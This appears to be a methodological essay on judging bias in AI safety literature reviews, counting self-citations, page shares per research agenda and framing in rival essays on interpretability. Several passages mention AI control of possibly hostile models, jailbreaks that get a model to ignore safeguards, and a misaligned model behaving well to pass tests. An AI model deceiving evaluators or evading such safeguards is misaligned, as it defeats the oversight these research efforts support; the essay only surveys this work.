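A reader can avoid estimating p and k by counting the review authors' names both in the review's references and in a bibliography that other people compiled. Team size and the authors' habits of working together affect both counts, so most of the difference between them comes from scope, quality, the authors' knowledge of their own work, or bias.

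### One count from two bibliographies

The figures below were counted by hand for this reference. A bibliography entry counts if it prints the name of at least one of the Google DeepMind report's thirty authors. For that report, the count covers 666 entries, from one near the start of the letter A (on Big Sleep, a Google project that uses language models to find software flaws) to the end of the list.

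The outside baseline is the first 309 references in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They support the chapter on what general-purpose AI is and can do, and the opening pages on AI-generated content and crime. Taking every fifth reference from the whole list would have been better, because it would have included references from the sections on loss of control and technical safeguards, where Google DeepMind's safety researchers are more likely to appear.

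To apply the same check to both sides, a second count covered the 34 people who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: the chair, lead writers, chapter leads, core writers and writing group.

| Bibliography | References counted | With one of the 30 Google DeepMind authors | With one of the 34 International AI Safety Report writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 666 | 65 (9.8%) | 29 (4.4%) |
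| Bengio and colleagues | 309 | 4 (1.3%) | 27 (8.7%) |

The Google DeepMind authors take up 7.5 times as large a share of their own review's list as of the list in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report's writers take up twice as large a share of its list as of Google DeepMind's. The report is independent and government-backed, but it cites its own writers almost as often as the company's review does, at least in this part of the list. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, helped to develop the kind of AI that the chapter explains, so three of the 27 are standard works on neural networks that any author might have cited.

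The ratio of 7.5 is very uncertain because it depends on only four matches in the second list. Even if the 309 references were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.3%, which would put the ratio between about 3 and 28.

Ambiguous author names add more uncertainty. Four other references in the second list include an "A. Wang", assumed here not to be Anna Wang of Google DeepMind. If all four were hers, the ratio would fall to 3.8. The count also left out two papers by an "R. Shah" who appears to be a different person from Rohin Shah. Including them would raise the Google DeepMind share only to 10.1%.

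The two bibliographies also shorten author lists differently. Shah and colleagues usually print no more than ten names per work, even for two technical reports on Google's Gemini models that have far more authors. The other list prints up to 17 names and then the last author. The 9.8% figure is therefore too low.

Differences in scope could explain much of the gap. Judging by their titles, only about ten of the 65 self-citations are on subjects that the first 309 references cover, such as definitions of intelligence, forecasts of progress and the training of chatbots. Most of the others concern ways to inspect, supervise or attack AI systems, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mostly covers after those 309 references. The count cannot separate a preference for the authors' own work from the fact that they study what their report is about.

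Counting entries by topic within one bibliography gives a better idea of where to look. The next table sorts entries in the Google DeepMind list by words in their titles. Patching copies a network's internal signals from one run to another to find which parts produce an answer. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question. Unlearning removes particular knowledge from a trained model.

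| Word or phrase in the title | Entries | With one of the 30 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | 5 | 4 |
| Sparse autoencoder (or SAE) | 7 | 3 |
| Debate | 11 | 1 |
| Unlearning (or unlearn) | 13 | 1 |

One paper, on using sparse autoencoders for unlearning, appears in two rows. The numbers are small, but they differ a lot between topics. On debate and unlearning, Shah and colleagues cite almost entirely other people's work, although debate is one form of the amplified oversight at the centre of their plan. They cite themselves more often on interpretability, and Nanda is an author of all four patching papers.

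Nanda's name is on 20 of the 65 self-citations. Seven of those would still count without him because another of the thirty authors is also on them. If he had not signed the report, the same references would have given a self-citation share of 7.8% instead of 9.8%. Anyone who compares reviews by raw share should first recalculate it without the most-cited author, to see whether the result describes the whole team or one productive person.

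### What is known about typical rates

There is no established normal rate of self-citation for field reviews in AI safety. Science-wide databases, such as the one John Ioannidis and colleagues published in 2019, mostly measure the percentage of citations a scientist receives that come from that scientist or co-authors. A review's author share is a percentage of the citations it gives. A scientist who has received 200 citations, 50 of them from her own papers, has a self-citation rate of 25% in the first sense. If four of the 40 references in her next paper are to her own work, her rate in the second sense is 10%. Rates from these databases can't serve as a baseline for a reference list without conversion.

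*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison by studying citations at the community level. It sorts 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences by the funding each acknowledged. Companies had funded 4,801 papers, public or non-profit bodies had funded 25,190, and 19,820 acknowledged no funding. The detailed analysis covers 2018 to 2022.

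Their Citation Preference Ratio compares the citations that a group of papers receives with the number it would receive if citations followed the supply of papers:

Citation Preference Ratio = citations to the group ÷ (all citations × the group's share of all papers)

A ratio of 1 means authors cite the group in proportion to its size. Industry-funded papers made up 9.6% of the sample, so at that ratio they would receive about 960 of every 10,000 citations. If they received 1,200, the ratio would be 1.25. Gnewuch and Ruas report that by 2021 AI researchers were citing industry-funded papers at a ratio above 1.

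The same formula can be applied to a review, with the review's references replacing the citations and its authors' share of the literature replacing the group's share of papers. But the formula treats every paper as equally worth citing. The industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for other funded papers and 10 for unfunded ones. Some of this gap may reflect the companies' prestige, but some reflects widely used tools such as PyTorch, a programming library that Meta created. An impartial reviewer would also cite such work more than its share of the literature would predict, so a ratio above 1 is not by itself evidence of favouritism. For a review, citations by outsiders are usually a better baseline than a count of papers.

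Gnewuch and Ruas used a second statistic to measure insularity. They took the percentage of citations from industry-funded papers that went to other industry-funded papers and subtracted the average percentage that all the funding groups gave to industry-funded papers. The difference was 2 percentage points, which they call moderate insularity. Industry-funded papers would have that result if, for example, they sent 20% of their citations to one another and the average was 18%.

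The paper's title includes "Greater Insularity", but in its results the publicly funded and unfunded groups favoured their own papers more strongly than the industry-funded group did. A preference for one's own group therefore looks normal in AI research.

The 2% may be a poor baseline for a company's safety review. The sample covers AI research in general, not safety specifically, and ends before most of the work that current reviews cite. It also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the version of the Scopus database used did not include it. The industry group pools all companies, so a Google-funded paper that cites a Meta-funded one counts as insular, although the two companies compete.

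Classifying papers by funding could also miss much of the self-citation that a reader of company-written reviews is looking for. Company staff often acknowledge no outside grant, so a paper they wrote entirely in-house would probably count as unfunded.

Gnewuch and Ruas wrongly say that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variance in citation counts. They found a correlation of 0.133, which has to be squared to give the variance explained, so the correct figure is under 2%. The error makes funding look far more important than their data show. A German state ministry and a research foundation funded their work, and they end by calling for more public support for researchers, so they too have an interest in how large the companies' influence appears.

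### Innocent explanations and how to test them

Self-citations often have good reasons, and a reader can check whether the most common ones apply. Each reference has to be checked separately, so it helps to copy every self-citation into a spreadsheet with the sentence it supports.

A review may cite its own authors often because few other people work on the topic. If they wrote most of the papers about patching, a fair list of those papers will mostly be theirs. To test this, a reader can search for the topic without using the review, count the papers that meet a fixed standard, and find the authors' share. If the thirty authors wrote a quarter of the patching papers that the search finds, the small number of researchers doesn't easily explain a share of four out of five in the review. If they wrote three-quarters, it explains nearly all of that share.

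The search must not depend on the authors' own circle. The interpretability review has a long bibliography on these methods, but Nanda and his colleague Arthur Conmy co-wrote it, so it would be a poor baseline for their company's report. A bibliography from AI ethics would err the other way. Its authors form a largely separate group, so almost any safety review would look insular by comparison.

Sometimes only the authors have the information. Shah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's own announcement of its Frontier Safety Framework when they describe how the company puts its strategy against misuse into practice, and no outsider could have been the original source for that. A self-citation is reasonable if no independent source supports the same sentence, though the reader should ask whether the cited source gives enough detail for others to check the claim. If the review leaves out an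 earlier or stronger source, the self-citation needs another explanation.

A review may also cite its authors' earlier papers because it continues that work. Shah and colleagues take their definition of AGI from *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper whose authors include two of the thirty, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise cites its 2025 edition. A reader can test this explanation by checking what would be lost if the reference were removed. Without the reference to *Levels of AGI*, readers of the company's report would not know where its central definition came from. But if a self-citation is one of six papers cited for a general statement that the other five also support, readers lose nothing when it is removed, and continuity does not explain why it is there.

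Even a necessary self-citation can favour the authors. A team that builds on its own definition of AGI also decides which systems its plan covers, and a different definition might have led to a different plan. For self-citations that pass the deletion test, a reader should check whether the review mentions alternatives and explains its choice.

The purpose of a self-citation also matters. One of the four patching papers warns that a version of the technique can produce an "interpretability illusion", in which researchers wrongly believe they have found the part of a network responsible for a behaviour. Nanda, who had helped to popularise the method, co-wrote that paper. The author share counts it the same way as a paper that recommends the method. Marking each self-citation as support, criticism, definition or background takes little extra time and separates these cases.

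Two coders should do the marking independently, at least for a sample, because the tests involve judgement. A coder who distrusts a company could accept vague matches and so find an outside source for almost any sentence, while one who admires the company could decide that every in-house result is unique. Their disagreements give a range for the unexplained share. If one coder can explain 50 of the 65 self-citations in the Google DeepMind list and the other only 35, then 15 to 30 references are unexplained, or roughly 2% to 5% of the list.

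### Blog posts and company web pages

Citation databases such as Scopus would have missed a noticeable part of the self-citation counted here because they leave out web publications. At least seven of the 65 references in the Google DeepMind list come from blogs, forums or other web publications, including a post on the company's own blog, two on the Alignment Forum, where safety researchers discuss their work, and two in Anthropic's online series on interpretability.

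Many company publications also name no individual authors, so an author count misses them even when it includes web pages. In the Google DeepMind report, at least nine further references list Google, DeepMind or the Gemini team as author or publisher but include none of the thirty names. They include the announcement of the Frontier Safety Framework and a Google Cloud page on how the company protects its systems. Adding them brings the total to 74 references, or 11.1%. The organisational share would be higher, because DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo, AlphaFold (protein structure) and AlphaCode (programming) are listed under other researchers' names.

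Gnewuch and Ruas found that the industry-funded share of conference papers fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and they suspect that companies turned to cheaper and faster ways to publish. Their examples are the technical reports for Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out as a preprint and on a company website. If they are right, databases of conference papers will capture less and less of what company researchers write and cite.

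A coder should work from the review's printed reference list and record the host of each web page as well as its authors. The host matters most for pages that name no author, because these can count only as organisational self-citations. For a forum post, the coder should look up who employed the author when it was posted, since the forum is usually not the employer. If the author uses a pseudonym, marking the author as unknown is better than guessing.

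Web publication also produces duplicates, because authors often post a preprint and later publish the same work in a journal or at a conference. The first 309 references of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* contain at least three works twice. Anson Ho, one of the report's writers, co-authored one of them, a study of whether AI developers will run out of training data. Merging the duplicates reduces the writers' self-citations from 27 to 26 and their share of the references from 8.7% to 8.5%. The change is trivial here but could be large in a short bibliography, or for a group that publishes each result as a blog post, a preprint and a conference paper.

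## Measuring how much space each research agenda gets

A review can cite rival work fairly and still spend most of its pages on the agenda its authors prefer. A reader can check for this by measuring each agenda's coverage share, the fraction of the review's pages, headings or listed works that it receives:

coverage share = space for one agenda ÷ space for all agendas

An agenda's share of a review's pages means little without a baseline. If an agenda fills 30% of the pages but accounts for 10% of the papers on the subject, it gets three times the space its output would suggest. The reader should then check for the same innocent explanations as with self-citation.

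### Choosing what to count

Page count is the best guide to how much a reader will learn about an agenda, but a difficult method takes more pages to explain than a simple one. Headings are quick to count from a contents list, though one may cover half a page and the next ten. Listed works are the easiest to compare with a baseline, because most baselines also count works, but one project can produce a single long paper or six short ones.

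Whatever the unit, it helps to list the agendas before counting. Otherwise the list will follow the review's own headings, and any agenda the review omits will be missing from the count instead of scoring zero. Introductions and background chapters are best left out of the total, since a long introduction would make every agenda look neglected.

### How Google DeepMind's report divides its pages

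The contents list of the Google DeepMind report gives each section's starting page, so a reader can work out the length of each section to within about a page. The main text runs from page 15 to page 108, and 64 of those pages deal with the four risk areas.

| Risk area | Pages describing the risk | Pages on remedies | Total | Share of the 64 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 3 | 14 | 17 | 27% |
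| Misalignment | 6 | 38 | 44 | 69% |
| Mistakes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3% |
| Structural risks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2% |

The other 29 pages contain the introduction, a discussion of how to act on limited evidence, and the authors' assumptions about how AGI will develop. Five of those pages describe AGI's benefits, which is more space than mistakes and structural risks receive combined.

Shah and colleagues explicitly set both of those areas aside, and their reasons depend on their definition of severe harm, which covers only incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. They leave the exact threshold to society, but harms that happen regularly, such as fatal car crashes, fall below it.

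In their example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They are confident in ordinary safety engineering because human mistakes, which it already handles, very rarely cause severe harm, but they concede that this is partly because the bar for severe harm is so high. With a lower bar, the case for leaving mistakes out would be weaker. Bad advice from a medical chatbot, however common, would mostly fall below the current bar.

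Structural risks are different because Shah and colleagues call them "a much bigger category" but still give them one page. They explain that a developer has limited power over norms and institutions, and that each risk often needs its own approach. A company would also benefit if readers saw competition between AI developers as somebody else's problem, so a checker should look harder at this omission than at the other. However, Shah and colleagues also describe governance as at least as important as technical work, and warn that one developer's restraint may achieve little if an incautious rival races ahead, which is some evidence that the omission isn't self-serving.

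Of the 38 pages on remedies for misalignment, 10 (26%) cover interpretability, more than any other topic. Amplified oversight takes seven, robust training and monitoring together take six, and safer design patterns, which trade some other quality of a system for safety, take five. Shorter sections fill the remaining 10. This ranking is a little surprising, because the plan starts with amplified oversight and treats interpretability as an aid to the main defences. Shah and colleagues also say that interpretability cannot yet be used in the ways they hope.

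Counting headings would give interpretability only one of the chapter's nine main sections, or 11%. Counting by chapter can also mislead. Computer security gets one page in the misalignment chapter, but the misuse chapter has about six on monitoring, restricting access and protecting model weights, and much of that applies to both problems.

### A plan or a survey

A coverage share that is reasonable in a plan can be misleading in a survey, because a plan describes what its authors intend to do and a survey describes what a field does. A survey that omits an active agenda is incomplete, but a plan can omit one by choice, and critics then have to argue that the choice is bad.

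Shah and colleagues call their plan a research agenda and a roadmap, and say that they "do not aim to exhaustively cover the field". They chose the areas they consider most important for a frontier AI company, favouring those that already have empirical support or seem necessary for reducing risk. They leave some work to others, including agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and goals mathematically. They think agent foundations is worth funding because it could provide more safety over a longer period.

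Much of the report nonetheless reads like a survey. Its title doesn't indicate whose approach to AGI safety it describes. The interpretability section, like a textbook, has subsections on how the methods vary, how people could use them and which techniques exist, and the bibliography is long. The disclaimer that the report does not cover the field is on page 16, at the end of the introduction, after a long summary that many readers will have taken for the whole document.

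A student could therefore conclude that interpretability is the largest topic in AGI safety, and an official could conclude that structural risks are minor, which is the opposite of what Shah and colleagues say.

When it isn't clear whether a review is a research plan or a survey of the field, a reader can look at the reasons given for omitting a topic. "We are not well placed to work on this" fits a plan, while "Little research exists on this" is a claim about the field that a reader can check.

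### What three companies published before August 2024

One baseline for a company's plan is what companies publish. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept 80 papers on safe AI development, meaning technical work to make systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They drew up 11 categories from earlier research agendas and conversations with experts, and assigned each paper to the category that fitted best.

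| Category | What it covers | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Training on people's judgements, even where judging is hard | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Turning a network's internals into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Better worst-case behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
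| Power-seeking tendencies | Whether systems seek power, and how to inhibit it | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Accurate reports by a system of its beliefs and reasoning | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Systems built to be safe, for example with formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Making models worse at dangerous tasks | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Simple demonstrations of deception, built for study | 1 | 1% |
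| Multi-agent safety | Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | AI control | 0 | 0% |

Published papers are an imperfect measure of effort. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to hide interpretability research but may hold back some work on robustness, because publishing it could help attackers. The 24% for interpretability is therefore probably higher than its share of the companies' work.

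To allow for unpublished research and to predict what companies would do next, Delaney and colleagues also considered three commercial reasons for a company to work on each category. Safety research can improve its reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. For example, researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, for safety, but it also made chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend. Delaney and colleagues did not consider the values of the companies' staff, because it was unclear how those would affect the choice between categories.

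They concluded that three categories had few or no papers and were unlikely to become much more attractive to companies: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. AI control had no papers either, but they left it off that list, presumably because they expected companies to take more interest in it, as has since happened. Google DeepMind's 2025 report made control its second line of defence against misalignment, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 22 outputs on control and names all three companies among the groups working on it. If the 2024 figures were used as a current baseline, a review with even one page on control would appear to give it too much space.

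Their paper is still useful for judging the Google DeepMind report, which appeared nine months after their data end. Interpretability takes up 10 of the report's 52 pages on remedies (19%), compared with 24% of the companies' papers. The Shallow review is a better baseline for the misalignment chapter alone, because both leave out misuse. Its interpretability entries list 202 outputs, about a quarter of its roughly 800 links, and interpretability takes up 26% of the chapter's pages. The report often cites its own authors' work on interpretability, but neither baseline suggests that it gives the topic too much space.

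Human feedback gets a smaller share of the report than of the baseline. It accounts for 39% of the companies' papers, but the closest sections, on amplified oversight and on guiding a model's behaviour, take up nine of the report's 52 pages (17%). Much human feedback research improves current chatbots, so the report's focus on AGI probably explains some of the gap.

### What companies and universities published up to 2025

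Delaney and colleagues counted only work on developing safe systems, so their figures cannot show whether companies neglect what happens after release. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* by comparing five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

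Strauss and colleagues started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, taken from the OpenAlex index and from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They kept the roughly half whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing". A language model then classified 1,178 of these as being about safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. To avoid counting joint papers twice, Strauss and colleagues divided each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half a paper and half the citations.

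The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, most of it before release. Universities did almost all the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words associated with eight high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. The search found 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%). None dealt with the risk that people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them.

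Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of deployed systems. They argue that companies have commercial reasons not to publicise the harm their products do, while outside researchers cannot get the usage logs they would need to study it. Both claims are plausible, but the percentages support the second better than the first. Universities have no products to protect, so commercial incentives do not directly explain why only 6% of their papers studied these risks. Those incentives might explain why the companies' rate was lower still. At the universities' rate, the five companies would have published about 93 such papers in just over five years, instead of 67.

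The 4% is also a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Strauss and colleagues report in a footnote that safety and reliability papers made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. A reader who saw only that comparison might conclude that universities, rather than companies, were neglecting safety.

### How the unit changes the answer

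In the same sample, universities lead on papers and companies lead on citations.

| | Universities | Companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| Citations to those papers | 78,858 | 119,845 | 60% |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 | |

A reviewer could use this table to defend giving companies 30% of the space or 60%. Paper counts suit a review of who is working on what. Citation counts come closer to measuring influence, but they are less stable because a few papers receive so many. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to lack the citations of a 2022 OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by 73% and the five companies' combined total by 11%.

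Counting citations instead of papers also changes the comparison in the high-risk areas. Universities published 53 papers on medical uses and companies published nine, but the company papers had more citations (1,239 against 880). Across all eight areas, university and company papers have almost equal citation totals, at about 5,000 each.

Number of staff is a third possible unit. Arb Research estimates the full-time equivalent staff for many of the agendas in the Shallow review, counting two people who work half-time as one.

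| Agenda | Aim | Outputs listed | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | Find recognisable concepts inside a network, mostly with sparse autoencoders | 44 | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms a network has learned | 33 | 100–200 |
| AI control | Get useful work safely from a model that may be hostile | 22 | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions | Explain how systems form concepts | 10 | 1–10 |
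| Agent foundations | Define agency, goals and related ideas | 10 | None given |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and answers while a model is in use | 6 | 100 or more |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Use simple interpretability tools on specific safety problems | 3 | 30–60 |

Control has almost four times as many outputs as safeguards, but safeguards has at least twice as many staff. The likely reason is that much of the work on safeguards is engineering inside companies, which rarely produces a paper. Sparse coding has 4.4 times as many outputs as natural abstractions but between five and 100 times as many staff. Dividing a review's space by outputs would therefore favour small theoretical agendas whose members write many posts, while dividing it by staff would favour whatever companies employ people to do. Agent foundations could not be ranked by staff.

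The staff figures are rough guesses with wide ranges, and some may overlap. Pragmatic interpretability and a catch-all entry called "Other interpretability" have the same estimate and the same list of names, so the same people may be counted twice. The output counts can also mislead, even where every entry is accurate. One OpenAI paper on how narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly appears in four places, under the company and under three agendas. One of the 44 outputs on sparse coding, a paper on sparse autoencoders that learn different features from the same data, is also listed among the critiques of that agenda, but it adds to the total just as a supporting paper would.

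One productive researcher can also enlarge an agenda. The *Sparse Coding* page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's website shows 43 works with full author lists. Neel Nanda is listed on 12 of them, and at least one of the Google DeepMind report's thirty authors is listed on 15. The review's list of Google DeepMind's outputs includes an update in which the company's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. A newcomer choosing a topic would want to know about that announcement as well as the 44 outputs from the past year.

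### Checking the critics' choices

Strauss and colleagues belong to the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, and three foundations funded their work. They recommend that companies give accredited researchers access to records of how deployed systems behave, and a finding that companies neglect those systems directly supports this recommendation. Tim O'Reilly, one of the four authors, founded O'Reilly Media, which publishes books on running and monitoring language models, though that commercial interest is small. Their 96 references include only three of their own essays and two O'Reilly Media books.

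Strauss and colleagues' choice of categories matters more. One category is called "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", so every paper the language model put there counted as work done before release. The definition of another, on risks after release, mentions companies' commercial incentives and pursuit of profit. Each paper could go into only one category. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that several papers on persuasion and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users, went into alignment and other categories, including some that were relatively well cited. They used the separate word search partly to recover these papers.

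The accuracy of the sorting is also hard to judge. The model worked from titles and abstracts, and 92 abstracts were missing. Strauss and colleagues do not report how often its choices matched a person's, and they name three different OpenAI models in different parts of the paper. They also give two sets of totals after dividing papers among institutions. The 4% and 6% come from the larger set. The smaller set, of 1,272 company papers and 3,140 university papers, would give about 5% and 7%.

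Delaney and colleagues have a milder stake. They planned to follow their paper with recommendations to governments and philanthropists about what to fund, and gaps in company research make such recommendations more useful. They also used a language model, but only to check the categories they had assigned. They published the full list of papers and their categories, so readers who disagree with a category can change it and recalculate. When they found that an error in their code had excluded relevant papers, they issued a corrected version and kept the old one available.

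Strauss and colleagues say their results broadly confirm the earlier study, but they took some of their Anthropic and OpenAI papers from Delaney and colleagues' dataset.

The 4% depends most on what counts as high-risk. The medical terms are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search could miss a paper on diagnosing cancer from scans. None of the eight lists has a term for biological weapons, and the closest to cyberattacks is "phishing". Shah and colleagues would rank those dangers near the top and leave out most of the medical and financial errors that Strauss and colleagues count. Because the word lists are in the paper, a reader could add "cyberattack", "jailbreak" and "biological weapon" and rerun the search on OpenAlex to see whether the companies still come out behind.

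## Checking how rival agendas are described

The share of coverage a review gives each agenda does not measure framing, which is the choice of words, standards and placement that makes an agenda look strong or weak. Two pages about a rival method count the same whether they explain its best result or list its failures. A reader can check framing by comparing two passages from the same review.

### Reading two passages side by side

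The reader takes the passage in which the authors describe an agenda they work on and puts it next to their passage on a competing one. Both passages should do the same job, because an introduction to one method will naturally be kinder than a verdict on another. The reader then compares five things:

- Standard of evidence: mark each claim as a hope, a result or a failure. A slanted review judges the authors' method by what it might do one day and the rival by what it has done so far.
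- Strongest version: note which variant and which results represent each agenda, and whether the rival's own researchers would have chosen them.
- Replies to criticism: see whether the authors mention objections to both agendas, and whether they answer only the objections to their own.
- Labels: replace each loaded word with a neutral one and see whether the claim still persuades.
- Placement: find where the weaknesses of each agenda appear. More people read a heading than a footnote.

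The reader can also consider whether people who work on the rival agenda would accept the passage as a whole as a fair account of their aims, methods and best results. They need not accept the verdict, since few researchers would agree that their work has failed. The surest way to find out is to ask one of them. Otherwise, the reader can compare the passage with those researchers' recent writing.

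Not every difference in how a review describes rival agendas reflects bias. If researchers have worked on one method for ten years and on another for two, the older one will have more failures to report. The reader should then compare the newer method's results with what the older one had achieved after two years.

### Amodei's case for interpretability

Two essays from 2025 are good practice for checking how rival agendas are described. In April, Dario Amodei argued for mechanistic interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which has made the agenda central to its research since its founding. In May, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued against the agenda in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Both essays are openly persuasive, so they need not be as balanced about rival views as a field review should be.

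Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power and where its safeguards are weak. He bets that researchers will have one within five to ten years, and says Anthropic's goal for 2027 is interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems". He asks other companies to invest more, suggests that governments use export controls on chips to gain time, and mentions vacancies on Anthropic's interpretability team. He also writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, which makes the financial interest explicit.

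The clearest pair of passages concerns jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Amodei rejects filters as a full solution because there are so many possible jailbreaks and developers can discover them only by trial. He writes that interpretability "might" allow developers to block all of them systematically. He is comparing the present weaknesses of filters with what interpretability might eventually do. The body of the essay also omits the strongest version of the rival approach, filters that Anthropic's own researchers had tested against thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks and described in a paper earlier in 2025.

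He treats behavioural testing similarly. In a footnote he compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which he calls unreliable though not necessarily useless. But few researchers who test behaviour rely on asking the model. Shah and colleagues accept his underlying point, that a misaligned model might behave well in order to pass, but they describe a stronger version of the test, which gives the model a realistic opportunity to misbehave that it cannot easily distinguish from ordinary use.

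Amodei is more candid about the weaknesses of his own agenda. He reports that Anthropic found over 30 million concepts in one of its models, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more, so the share found would be roughly 3% or less. He also admits that there is a gap between the theory and its practical use, and that his history of the field is influenced by where he has worked. These admissions are all in the main text.

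The most important omission from the body of Amodei's essay is a March 2025 announcement by Google DeepMind researchers that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, the method behind Anthropic's 30 million concepts. Amodei urges Google DeepMind to put more resources into interpretability, so a reader would come away thinking that the company had neglected the field, when some of its researchers had worked on the leading method and been disappointed.

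### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against it

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced representation engineering (RepE). Researchers using RepE look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a quality such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out most of the detail, including the unusual cases in which a system is most likely to do harm. They recommend starting with large-scale patterns, as RepE does.

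They apply different standards of evidence to interpretability research and RepE. Under the heading "High Investment, No Returns", they report a failure or serious limitation in each of five lines of interpretability research. For RepE, they list four successes, including making models more honest and getting them to unlearn dangerous knowledge. They give no figures for these successes, compare none of them with a simpler method, and mention no failures.

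Hendrycks also co-wrote a 2024 paper that introduced RMU, a method for removing dangerous knowledge by changing a model's internal representations. Shah and colleagues cite a forum post from the same year that criticizes the method, "Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow", by Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai. Arditi has published with Neel Nanda, so the post may have its own slant, but the essay should have mentioned the objection.

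Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe RepE more favourably, calling it "a promising emerging field" while saying that mechanistic interpretability has had more than a decade to prove itself. Yet the best-known early papers on sparse autoencoders for language models came out in 2023, the same year as the original RepE paper. Hendrycks and Hiscott also suggest that researchers like the mechanistic approach because of "neat aesthetic tastes", and that it receives attention largely because of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Even if this explains why people favour the approach, they could still be right to favour it.

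Proponents of mechanistic interpretability would probably reject three parts of the description. Saliency maps, one of the five lines, highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer, but don't try to identify the mechanism that produced it. The argument about short explanations is strongest against a complete account of a model, which few proponents expect soon. Shah and colleagues call even a full inventory of a model's concepts extremely ambitious and likely out of reach of current techniques. They list more modest uses, such as debugging failures, for which rough evidence is enough. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which highlighting the most influential words cut the time people needed to find a model's errors by 35%, a result that is hard to reconcile with the claim that returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

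The opening sentence of Hendrycks and Hiscott's article exists in two versions. In the newsletter, they write that Google DeepMind was deprioritising "its work on mechanistic interpretability". In the website copy, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), the sentence mentions only sparse autoencoders, "their leading approach" to the subject. The newsletter presents a decision about one method as a retreat from the whole agenda. Both versions describe the decision correctly further down.

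Two readers replied beneath the newsletter version. One objected that RepE also rests on an unproven assumption, that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in a model's internal signals. The other accepted the record of failures but reported an experiment on a small language model in which groups of features found with sparse autoencoders had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. That reader thought the two approaches were less distinct than the essay implied. Both readers were advertising their own research, so the same checks apply to them.

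None of this shows that either essay's conclusion is wrong. Advocates know their method's problems as well as its results. Amodei could explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret because his colleagues had been stuck on that problem. A method may also deserve a harsh description. Equal praise for a method that works and one that doesn't would be a worse distortion than most of those above. Readers can reasonably ask authors to apply the same tests to their own methods and to rival ones, and to report the results even when they are embarrassing.

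### When two texts describe the same study

Sometimes two texts by different authors describe the same study, and the reader can compare the descriptions. Shah and colleagues appear to cover the same three experiments that the essayists use.

| Study | In the essay | In the Google DeepMind report |
|---|---|---|
| Teams search for a flaw that others deliberately trained into a model | Amodei: several teams found it, and some made good use of interpretability tools | Success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed |
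| Researchers randomise parts of an image classifier and redraw its saliency maps | Hendrycks and Hiscott: the maps barely changed | The maps looked the same for some algorithms and some parts of the network |
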